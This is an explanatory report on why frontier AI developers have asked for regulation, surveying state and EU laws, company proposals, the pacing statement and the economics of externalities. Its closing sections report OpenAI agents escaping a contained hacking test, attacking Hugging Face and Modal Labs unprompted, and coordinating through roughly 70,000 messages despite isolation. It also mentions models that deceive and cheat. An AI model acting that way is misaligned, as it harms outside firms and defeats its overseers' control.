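# Why frontier AI developers have asked for regulation, and what markets and self-regulation miss

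## Background: the developers, the terms and the rules now in force

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Several of them have repeatedly asked governments to regulate their work, and in 2026 some also asked for help slowing it down. Companies more often lobby against rules on their own products, so people have offered two competing explanations for these requests, though both could apply to the same one. One is that the companies foresee harms that neither competition nor their own policies will prevent. The other is that they expect the rules to favor them, for instance because a costly requirement burdens a small rival more than a large firm.

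### The developers and their models

The American-owned group consists of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, founded by Elon Musk and now owned by his rocket company, SpaceX. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. They publish the weights of many of their models, which are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with enough hardware can then run a copy, and a rule about how a company serves its customers has little effect on copies that others are already running.

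Capability is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers use the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. California's act (reproduced in the AI law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) all define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later training that refines its behavior. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take just under four months to do that many.

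The three acts put their heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The total includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a laboratory with little revenue of its own can still qualify if it belongs to a big group.

The European Union sets lower thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language or images normally counts as general-purpose above 10^23 operations, and the EU AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 matches the most advanced models. A provider can dispute that presumption, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can put a model below 10^25 in the same category. Computation is an imperfect proxy for ability, since better methods can achieve the same ability with less computation. The 10^25 threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose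 AI obligations under the AI Act*, and a California agency must recommend updates to that state's definitions every year from 2027.

### Terms from economics and law

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in the decision and isn't reflected in any price. The textbook case is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbors' laundry. The owner pays for coal and labor but not for the extra washing, so he produces more smoke than he would if he had to pay for it.

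Systemic risk is the risk that failure spreads between connected institutions or hits many of them at once. In a bank run, people who hear that one bank is in trouble withdraw their money from others, and a sound bank can fail because it cannot turn its loans into cash overnight. An inspector who had checked only that bank might have found nothing wrong. The European Commission uses the term in a separate legal sense, for large-scale harm from the most advanced AI models.

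Self-regulation means rules that companies write, apply and can change themselves, alone or as an industry. For example, the American film studios' trade association runs the film ratings system, and no law requires a studio to take part. In AI, the main form of self-regulation is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

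Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. States cannot set airline fares, for example, because Congress has barred them from doing so. Preemption can replace state rules with a national rule or remove them without a replacement. California's act similarly overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. A taxi commission that caps the number of licenses protects the current license holders, while passengers wait longer and pay more. Capture can happen without bribery. The firms know the trade best and care most about each decision, so officials hear from them more than from anybody else.

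### The four dangers

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. The state acts cover some of the same risks under the term "catastrophic risk". Their shared definition requires a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It therefore excludes harm that builds up over many small incidents, however large the total.

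A cyberattack is a break-in to computer systems to steal, spy or sabotage. Models that find software flaws quickly make attacks cheaper, and Amodei thinks this danger is already here. He points to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, and to the possible disruption of banks and critical infrastructure. The statutory wording is narrower than his concern because it covers a cyberattack only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so it does not cover a criminal who steers a model step by step through a company's network.

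The worry about biological weapons is that someone without the training to make or spread a dangerous pathogen might get the missing expertise from a chatbot. The state acts use the phrase "expert-level assistance" and also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. They exclude information that a person could find elsewhere in much the same form.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The statutes describe this as a model "evading the control" of either one. Amodei expects biological risks to follow soon after the cyber risks, and thinks serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind".

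Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers, such as writing code, running experiments and training the next model. If each generation speeds up the development of the next, the result is recursive self-improvement. Amodei lists it as a danger because it could accelerate the other three, and dangerous capabilities could then arrive before anyone had built the tests and safeguards for them. None of the three state acts mentions it in the definition of catastrophic risk. Their closest provision requires large developers to send officials regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their *internal* use of models. This matters because automated research takes place inside the company, possibly long before a model is released.

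### The law as of December 2026

The United States has no binding federal statute on frontier safety. Members of Congress have proposed several, and the White House Accord of September 2026 consists of voluntary commitments. Meanwhile, federal officials have relied on older powers. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock recounts in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public altogether. Bullock objects that the government improvised, using powers that nobody had designed for AI and giving the company no due process, though he takes no firm view on whether the decision was wise.

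Binding rules come from three states and the European Union, and two of the state laws have yet to start.

| Law | Start date | Main duty for the largest developers | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; file a disclosure statement | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
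| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

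California came first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act's central requirement is that a large developer write a framework describing how it sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects its model weights and how it uses outside assessors. The company chooses the thresholds and the responses, but the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty if it fails to follow its own framework. The act also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and forbids materially false statements about those risks.

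SB 53 thus makes self-regulation enforceable but sets no standard for how good it has to be. A developer may even loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A framework with little detail can also satisfy the law. Bullock's example is xAI's framework, which describes the company's practices only in cursory and general terms.

New York's act follows California's closely. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025 and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act adds an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and bills large developers for its costs. No large developer may operate a frontier model in New York without filing a current disclosure statement, which covers details such as ownership and contact persons.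 The penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day. None of the three states, however, can block a model for being dangerous, a power that Amodei wants the federal government to have.

The definition of a "critical safety incident" limits what companies must report, even though the reporting deadlines look strict. In all three acts, theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Two other kinds of event qualify: harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Under this wording, a regulator might never learn of an AI agent that broke into another company's computers but injured nobody.

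Illinois went further on verification with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the act's audit rule as the first of its kind. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit mainly checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act, not whether its models are safe. Bullock also argues that because developers choose and pay their auditors, auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient, and that the act gives Illinois no explicit power to write the detailed rules that might prevent this.

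The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documentation and share information with businesses that build on the model. Providers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model's training compute will reach 10^25 operations. They must also test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Publishing the weights of such a model does not exempt its provider from any of these requirements. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

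The duty to reduce risks is the main difference from the American acts, which require a developer to describe its approach and keep to it. The European list of harms is also longer. It includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyber offense and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

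European penalties are also much larger. Under *Article 101* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a company with €10 billion in annual turnover can be fined up to €300 million. A state's $1 million fine on a company with $10 billion in revenue is 0.01% of that revenue, although the state could seek several. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand access to a model, require measures against a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to keep these powers for cases where those dialogues fail. OpenAI and Anthropic may become the first such cases. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations of both could open in December 2026 over AI agents that hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and three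 other firms.

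## What developers have asked for since 2023, and the reasons they gave

The American state laws are milder than what two developers asked Congress for in 2023. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licenses. Licensing is a strict form of regulation because a company without a license may not proceed at all. Altman also proposed independent audits and safety tests, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers.

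Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee on July 25, 2023. He warned that within two or three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He recommended testing and auditing for new, more powerful models, better security along the supply chain from chips to model weights, and public money for research on how to measure what models can do. He said the science of testing was still at an early stage.

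### From licenses to disclosure

Anthropic's next major request, *The Case for Targeted Regulation* (October 2024), was narrower. It urged governments to act within eighteen months but did not propose licensing. Companies would publish their safety frameworks and risk evaluation results, and the government would have some way of checking that these were accurate. Anthropic also wanted incentives for companies to write better frameworks.

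In 2025 the developers divided over regulation. Anthropic supported the disclosure laws in California and New York, and when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Amodei opposed it and called for a federal disclosure standard. In March, OpenAI and Google both asked the White House for federal law to override state AI laws. Altman, who had proposed a license in 2023, told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

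Amodei later explained Anthropic's restraint in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the company could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons or act destructively on its own, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A statute written then might have created pointless compliance work and missed the main risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety framework, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks were left out. A statute is also much harder to amend than a company's own policy. He gives the same reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In his view, disclosure would supply the evidence for better-targeted laws later.

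This argument is reasonable, but a legislature that waits for evidence has to move quickly once the evidence arrives, and Amodei thinks the first steps of 2026 came at least a year late. The argument also explains Anthropic's path better than OpenAI's. In 2025, Altman objected to prior approval because he thought it would make the United States lose its lead, not because it was too early to know what to test for.

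### Three plans in the summer of 2026

OpenAI returned to asking for binding rules on June 2, when it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI the day before, and that in the same week Altman was meeting congressional leaders and two members of the House were circulating a bipartisan draft bill.

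The blueprint proposes that Congress turn the common core of the three state acts into a national law, and then preempt state laws on the same risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, would evaluate the most capable ones before release. It could recommend safeguards but not stop a release. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

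Amodei asked for more that same month, proposing that the government have the power to block a dangerous model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe airplane. He also expects that stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, if the strongest systems come to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes. He declined to propose those measures yet, for the same reason he had been cautious in 2024.

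On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

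Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a third plan in mid-July. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. It would be patterned on FINRA, a private organization that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight. AI companies would fund the body and technical experts would staff it, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026).

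Business analysts disagreed about whether an industry body could do this job. *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report, gives the view of an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who thought self-regulation unworkable because a for-profit company must put its shareholders first. Acceligence's chief information officer thought it could work where all the members face the same catastrophe. His example was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plants have reviewed one another since the Three Mile Island accident.

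### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, 2026, employees of several competing developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that society "may need the option to buy time", but that no company or country wants to slow down by itself. They therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

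The request is to prepare for a slowdown, without committing anyone to one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). "Pacing" means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development, so people who had refused to support a pause could sign. Jasmine Wang coined the term while working on safety at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter she wrote with Korbak and Balesni after the company fired all three.

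*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by August 2, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Many of the signatories held senior posts. They included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Microsoft employees also signed, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (Le360, 2026). The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that xAI was the one conspicuous absence.

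The signatories were still a small part of the workforce. thezvi reproduces a count from the first evening, based on LinkedIn headcounts, of 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%). The figures show that support was strongest at Anthropic and, across the companies, stronger among leading researchers than among staff in general. They don't show what the other employees thought, since many may not have seen the statement or may have preferred to stay out of it.

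Anthropic endorsed the statement outright and cited its own June research. OpenAI endorsed it more conditionally, saying it expected that "at some point in the future" acceleration might be so high that the world would need pacing. According to Axios, Altman also told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The statement therefore should not be read as a revolt by worried employees against their managers.

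Some people who were more afraid of AI than the signatories thought the text was too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, called it "softpedaling". He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity, and that readers would naturally think of security failures. thezvi agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate but defends it, arguing that a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories.

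### The autumn essays

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued that the slowdown itself should begin. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to reveal much about dangerous AI and nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Current models are capable enough to deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those failures directly. He thinks an extra year or two of this work before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger.

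He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that, since roughly the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its successors across the industry. The second is that OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, though no one had asked them to. He fears that a more capable group of agents with the same disposition could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

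Amodei's plan has three parts. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments. Third, the democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei accepts that China limits the second part, because Chinese projects will overtake American companies if those companies slow down by more than their lead.

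*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that support came within hours. Elon Musk, who had kept out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis called the direction correct but added that "the details need working through". All three endorsed a direction, which is much easier than accepting a particular limit on their own companies.

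The details began to appear on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. Speed limits would keep recursive self-improvement from becoming complete, and the law would also pace the frontier as a whole. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that one proposed speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next. It also quotes Amodei's reason for wanting a statute: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

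Other leaders called for limits the same day but did not endorse Amodei's list of proposals. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own memo, and Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's proposals. That is fair if it refers to the specific proposals, since by then few leaders of these companies still argued against regulation itself.

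### What changed the requests

Amodei's explanation fits the dates. In April, Anthropic revealed what Claude Mythos Preview could do to software security, and in June Amodei asked for binding rules. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on July 21, and Amodei asked for a slowdown in September. The plans published in June came before that disclosure, so the agent incidents cannot explain them. OpenAI based its blueprint instead on early signs of recursive self-improvement. But the attack does seem to have affected Altman. Axios reports that he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

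Politics had also changed. The September essay appeared less than eight weeks before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were pressing to act on AI and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because an alarming incident gives executives a reason to ask for rules whether they are worried or want a say before Congress writes them.

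### The reasons the developers gave

Across these documents the developers give six kinds of reason, and each needs its own evidence.

| Reason | In the developers' words | Source | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to third parties | "capable of killing large numbers of people if designed or operated poorly" | Amodei | Harm to outsiders that no price reflects |
| Speed beyond institutions' reach | "governance challenges that existing institutions are not equipped to address" | OpenAI | The costs of moving fast |
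| Competitive pressure | "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" | *Pacing the Frontier* | Why one developer does not slow down alone |
| Need for legal cover to coordinate | "legal certainty that allows frontier developers to collaborate on safety-related issues" | OpenAI | Why one developer does not slow down alone |
| Illegitimacy of private decisions | "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" | OpenAI | What voluntary commitments have delivered |
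| One national rulebook | "a single national framework that combines strong safeguards with regulatory certainty" | OpenAI | Self-interest as an explanation, and the lobbying record |

Harm to third parties would justify regulation even if there were only one AI company and the technology improved slowly. Amodei compares AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, where the law does not leave safety to the manufacturer, however well-meaning.

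Amodei also worries that Congress can take several years to pass a law, while AI models needed only four years to go from barely managing one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading developers. Testing models one at a time would not fix this, because each new model could pass its tests and models could still arrive faster than courts, agencies and security teams can adapt to them.

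Developers who cite competitive pressure imply that they would be more careful if they could do so without falling behind. Leo Gao of OpenAI put this strongly in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, comparing the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If he is right, persuading one company to behave well achieves little, and only a limit that binds every competitor at once would help.

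Developers have asked for legal cover because antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less, and an agreement to delay new models can look like that. A market-leading company quoted in Lawfare expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even plainly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" without government support.

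The argument from legitimacy would hold even if the companies made excellent decisions. OpenAI argues that a private firm has no mandate to decide how quickly a whole society should change, so elected governments must decide. Amodei, who is warier of the state, doubts that very powerful AI can safely be entrusted entirely to either governments or companies, and wants checks on both.

A developer that sells the same model in fifty states would save money by following one national set of rules, even if the model posed no danger. OpenAI argues on safety grounds that a national law is better suited to frontier risks because they are national or international in scope. But a weak federal law would also provide a single set of rules, so of all the developers' requests, this one is the weakest evidence of whether they are worried about those risks.

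### Where the companies differ

Developers disagree most sharply over who may stop a model. Anthropic wants the government to have that power. OpenAI's June blueprint left every release decision with the developer, while Hassabis wants an industry-funded body to vet models under federal oversight. Microsoft's position is the least specific. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, said in an interview that "there is no path forward without regulation", according to VandeHei and Allen.

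Anthropic and OpenAI also want to limit different things. Amodei's waiting period would restrict how quickly one model can help build another, while Altman and Brockman would limit how capable AI becomes compared with people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to cap superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues the goals its makers intended, might be impossible for people to control if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

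Their memo also includes the principle that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. This goes further than the June blueprint, under which a developer could release a model regardless of what CAISI recommended. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the memo's proposal for "evolving limits" a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His objection has some force until someone sets the thresholds and decides who can change them.

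None of these requests is a call to stop developing AI. Amodei considers a halt or general pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

### Dissent within the industry

Four days before the pacing statement, another group of companies, led by Microsoft, published a letter with a very different emphasis, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated July 24, 2026. Willison counts 235 companies among its signatories, including Amazon and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. They argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because intruders can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They also argued that if the world depends on a handful of closed models, each becomes a single point of failure,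 while many independent researchers can examine published weights and repair the weaknesses they find.

OpenAI later signed this letter too. A government could limit the speed of automated research at the largest laboratories and still allow companies to publish weights. The two aims conflict when a model with published weights is near the frontier, because nobody can recall the copies if it proves dangerous. Anthropic did not sign. In a reply three days later, it said it had never advocated a ban on open weights, but warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks and called for action against companies that train models on a competitor's outputs at industrial scale.

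Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already told reporters in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that safe development should happen in the open. Nvidia has a clear stake, since it sells more chips when more firms train models. Meta's record is more mixed. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. A year later its chief AI scientist signed the pacing statement as an individual.

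Investors have been the bluntest critics. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs many AI startups, argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that some executives were calling for regulation to form a government-protected cartel. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made a similar charge about the November plan. In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he wrote that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

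The strength of this objection depends on who would have to comply. The state acts have a revenue threshold and Amodei's June proposal has a computing threshold, so a small firm adapting an existing model might have no obligations. A startup trying to train its own frontier model would face compliance costs. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, because users can download and customize them until few safeguards remain. Exempting small models would protect startups but would not address that danger.

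In September, Sacks had also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, pushed back its release schedule and delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks.

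## Harm to outsiders that no price reflects

The first reason developers give for regulation is harm to third parties. Even without a race between developers, a firm may take too much risk when most of the damage from an accident would fall on others.

### What the firm counts and what society counts

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model early. Call its own gain from doing so *G*. Early release adds a probability *p* of an accident that does harm *H*, and the company expects to bear a share *s* of that harm, through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own systems. If it cares only about profit, it releases the model when

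*G* > *s* × *p* × *H*

Society has to count all of the harm, and also the benefit *B* that the release brings to everyone other than the company. Early release is worthwhile for society as a whole when

*G* + *B* > *p* × *H*

Suppose releasing a model early earns a firm $100 million and adds a 1% chance of $30 billion in harm. The expected harm is $300 million. If the firm bears a tenth of it, its own expected cost is only $30 million, so it releases the model, even if it knows the odds and wishes nobody ill. Other people bear the remaining $270 million. If nobody else benefits from the early release, society's expected net loss is $200 million.

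Now suppose customers get $250 million of value from the early release beyond what they pay for it. The firm's calculation stays the same, but society gains overall, so a regulator who blocked the release would make people worse off.

| $ million | The firm's own calculation | Society, no benefit to customers | Society, $250 million benefit to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to the firm | 100 | 100 | 100 |
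| Benefit to customers | not counted | 0 | 250 |
| Expected harm | −30 | −300 | −300 |
| Net result | +70 | −200 | +50 |

The customers' gain isn't strictly an externality, because they chose to buy the product. But AI does have positive externalities. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software and the maintainers repair it, everyone who runs that software is safer, including people who have never paid for AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and the developer would collect only a small part of the value.

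A firm can therefore also be too cautious. If early release earned it only $20 million but gave other people $300 million in benefits, the firm would hold the model back, since $20 million is less than its $30 million share of the expected harm. Society would lose a net benefit of $20 million. Judging whether a particular release does more harm than good requires estimates of its actual benefits and harms, as well as the theory of externalities.

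A release can benefit society overall even if the firm takes too little care. In the earlier example, the release leaves society $50 million better off. Stronger safeguards that cost $60 million and halved the risk would cut the expected harm by $150 million, so they would be well worth buying. But the firm's own share of that saving would be only $15 million, so it doesn't buy them. Amodei can therefore consistently believe that AI is enormously beneficial and that developers need regulation to make it safer.

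The arithmetic assumes that a 1% chance of a $30 billion disaster is no worse than a certain loss of $300 million, and that profits for shareholders can cancel out injuries to strangers. Many people would reject one or both assumptions, and rejecting either strengthens the case for caution.

### A tax or a bargain

Economics textbooks offer two main remedies. The first, which the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), is to tax an activity by the amount of harm it does to outsiders. In the example, a $270 million tax would raise the firm's expected cost from $30 million to $300 million, and it would no longer release the model. If customers stood to gain $250 million, that tax alone would prevent a worthwhile release, so the same reasoning supports adding a $250 million subsidy. The firm would then pay a net $20 million and expect to make $50 million,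 the same amount society would gain.

The right amount would be hard to set. Officials can measure the smoke from a chimney and study its effects on the people nearby, but a tax on an AI model would depend on the odds of an accident that may never have happened before. If the true probability in the example were 0.1% rather than 1%, the correct tax would be $27 million, a tenth as much. The tax would also have to fall whenever the company made the model safer. A flat fee for every release might lead the company to release fewer models, but would give it no reason to test them better.

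Ronald Coase, in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), pointed out that the parties can sometimes solve the problem by bargaining. For example, a factory's smoke might cost its neighbors $500 a year, and a filter might cost $200. If the neighbors have a legal right to clean air, the owner buys the filter. If the owner has a right to make smoke, the neighbors can offer him $300 to install one, and both sides gain. The owner installs the filter either way, but the law determines who pays for it. This works only when the legal rights are clear and bargaining takes little time or money.

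The outsiders in the AI example could in principle do the same. Their expected loss is $270 million and the firm's expected profit is $70 million, so both sides would be better off if the outsiders paid the firm any amount between the two to cancel the release. But the expected loss is only $2.70 per person when spread over 100 million people. Hardly anyone would negotiate over that, and each person would prefer that others pay, since a canceled release also protects those who contributed nothing.

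Often the victims can't take part in negotiations. If an accident could strike any of thousands of companies, none of them knows that it should be the one negotiating. People who will be harmed years from now, or who have already been harmed without noticing, are even less able to negotiate. Lawsuits can make up for some of this afterward, but only if the victim finds out who caused the harm.

### What the International AI Safety Report says about market failure

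Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review guided by more than 100 experts. They argue that private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. They give the example of sexual imagery made with AI without the consent of the person shown, who suffers psychological and social harm that isn't reflected in the cost of developing the product. They also list two other problems, competition that puts cautious companies at a disadvantage and uncertainty about who is legally liable.

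The passage is cautiously worded because much of its evidence is indirect. Bengio and colleagues support the general point about diffuse and delayed harm by citing a textbook on environmental policy, a review of the economics of tobacco regulation and a paper on short-term thinking before the 2008 financial crisis. These sources are good evidence that markets can fail in this way, but they aren't about AI companies. The references on the effects of competition are mostly mathematical models of idealized races.

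The passage gives no estimate of what share of AI's harm falls on outsiders, or of how much more developers would spend on safety if they bore all of it. The same report says that systematic data on how common and severe the harm is remain limited even for criminal uses such as fraud and non-consensual imagery, which are clearly harming people. So theory gives strong reason to expect too little investment in safety, but there is little direct measurement of the shortfall.

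The report appeared in February 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents harmed outsiders in two incidents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws without human help. It ran them with weakened safeguards in an environment meant to contain them. Quartz (2026) reports that the agents exploited a vulnerability in that environment and got into Hugging Face's working systems, compromising internal datasets and credentials. Axios names a second victim, the cloud computing company Modal Labs. Neither company had any say in whether or how OpenAI ran the test.

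The most detailed public account of the agents' behavior is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

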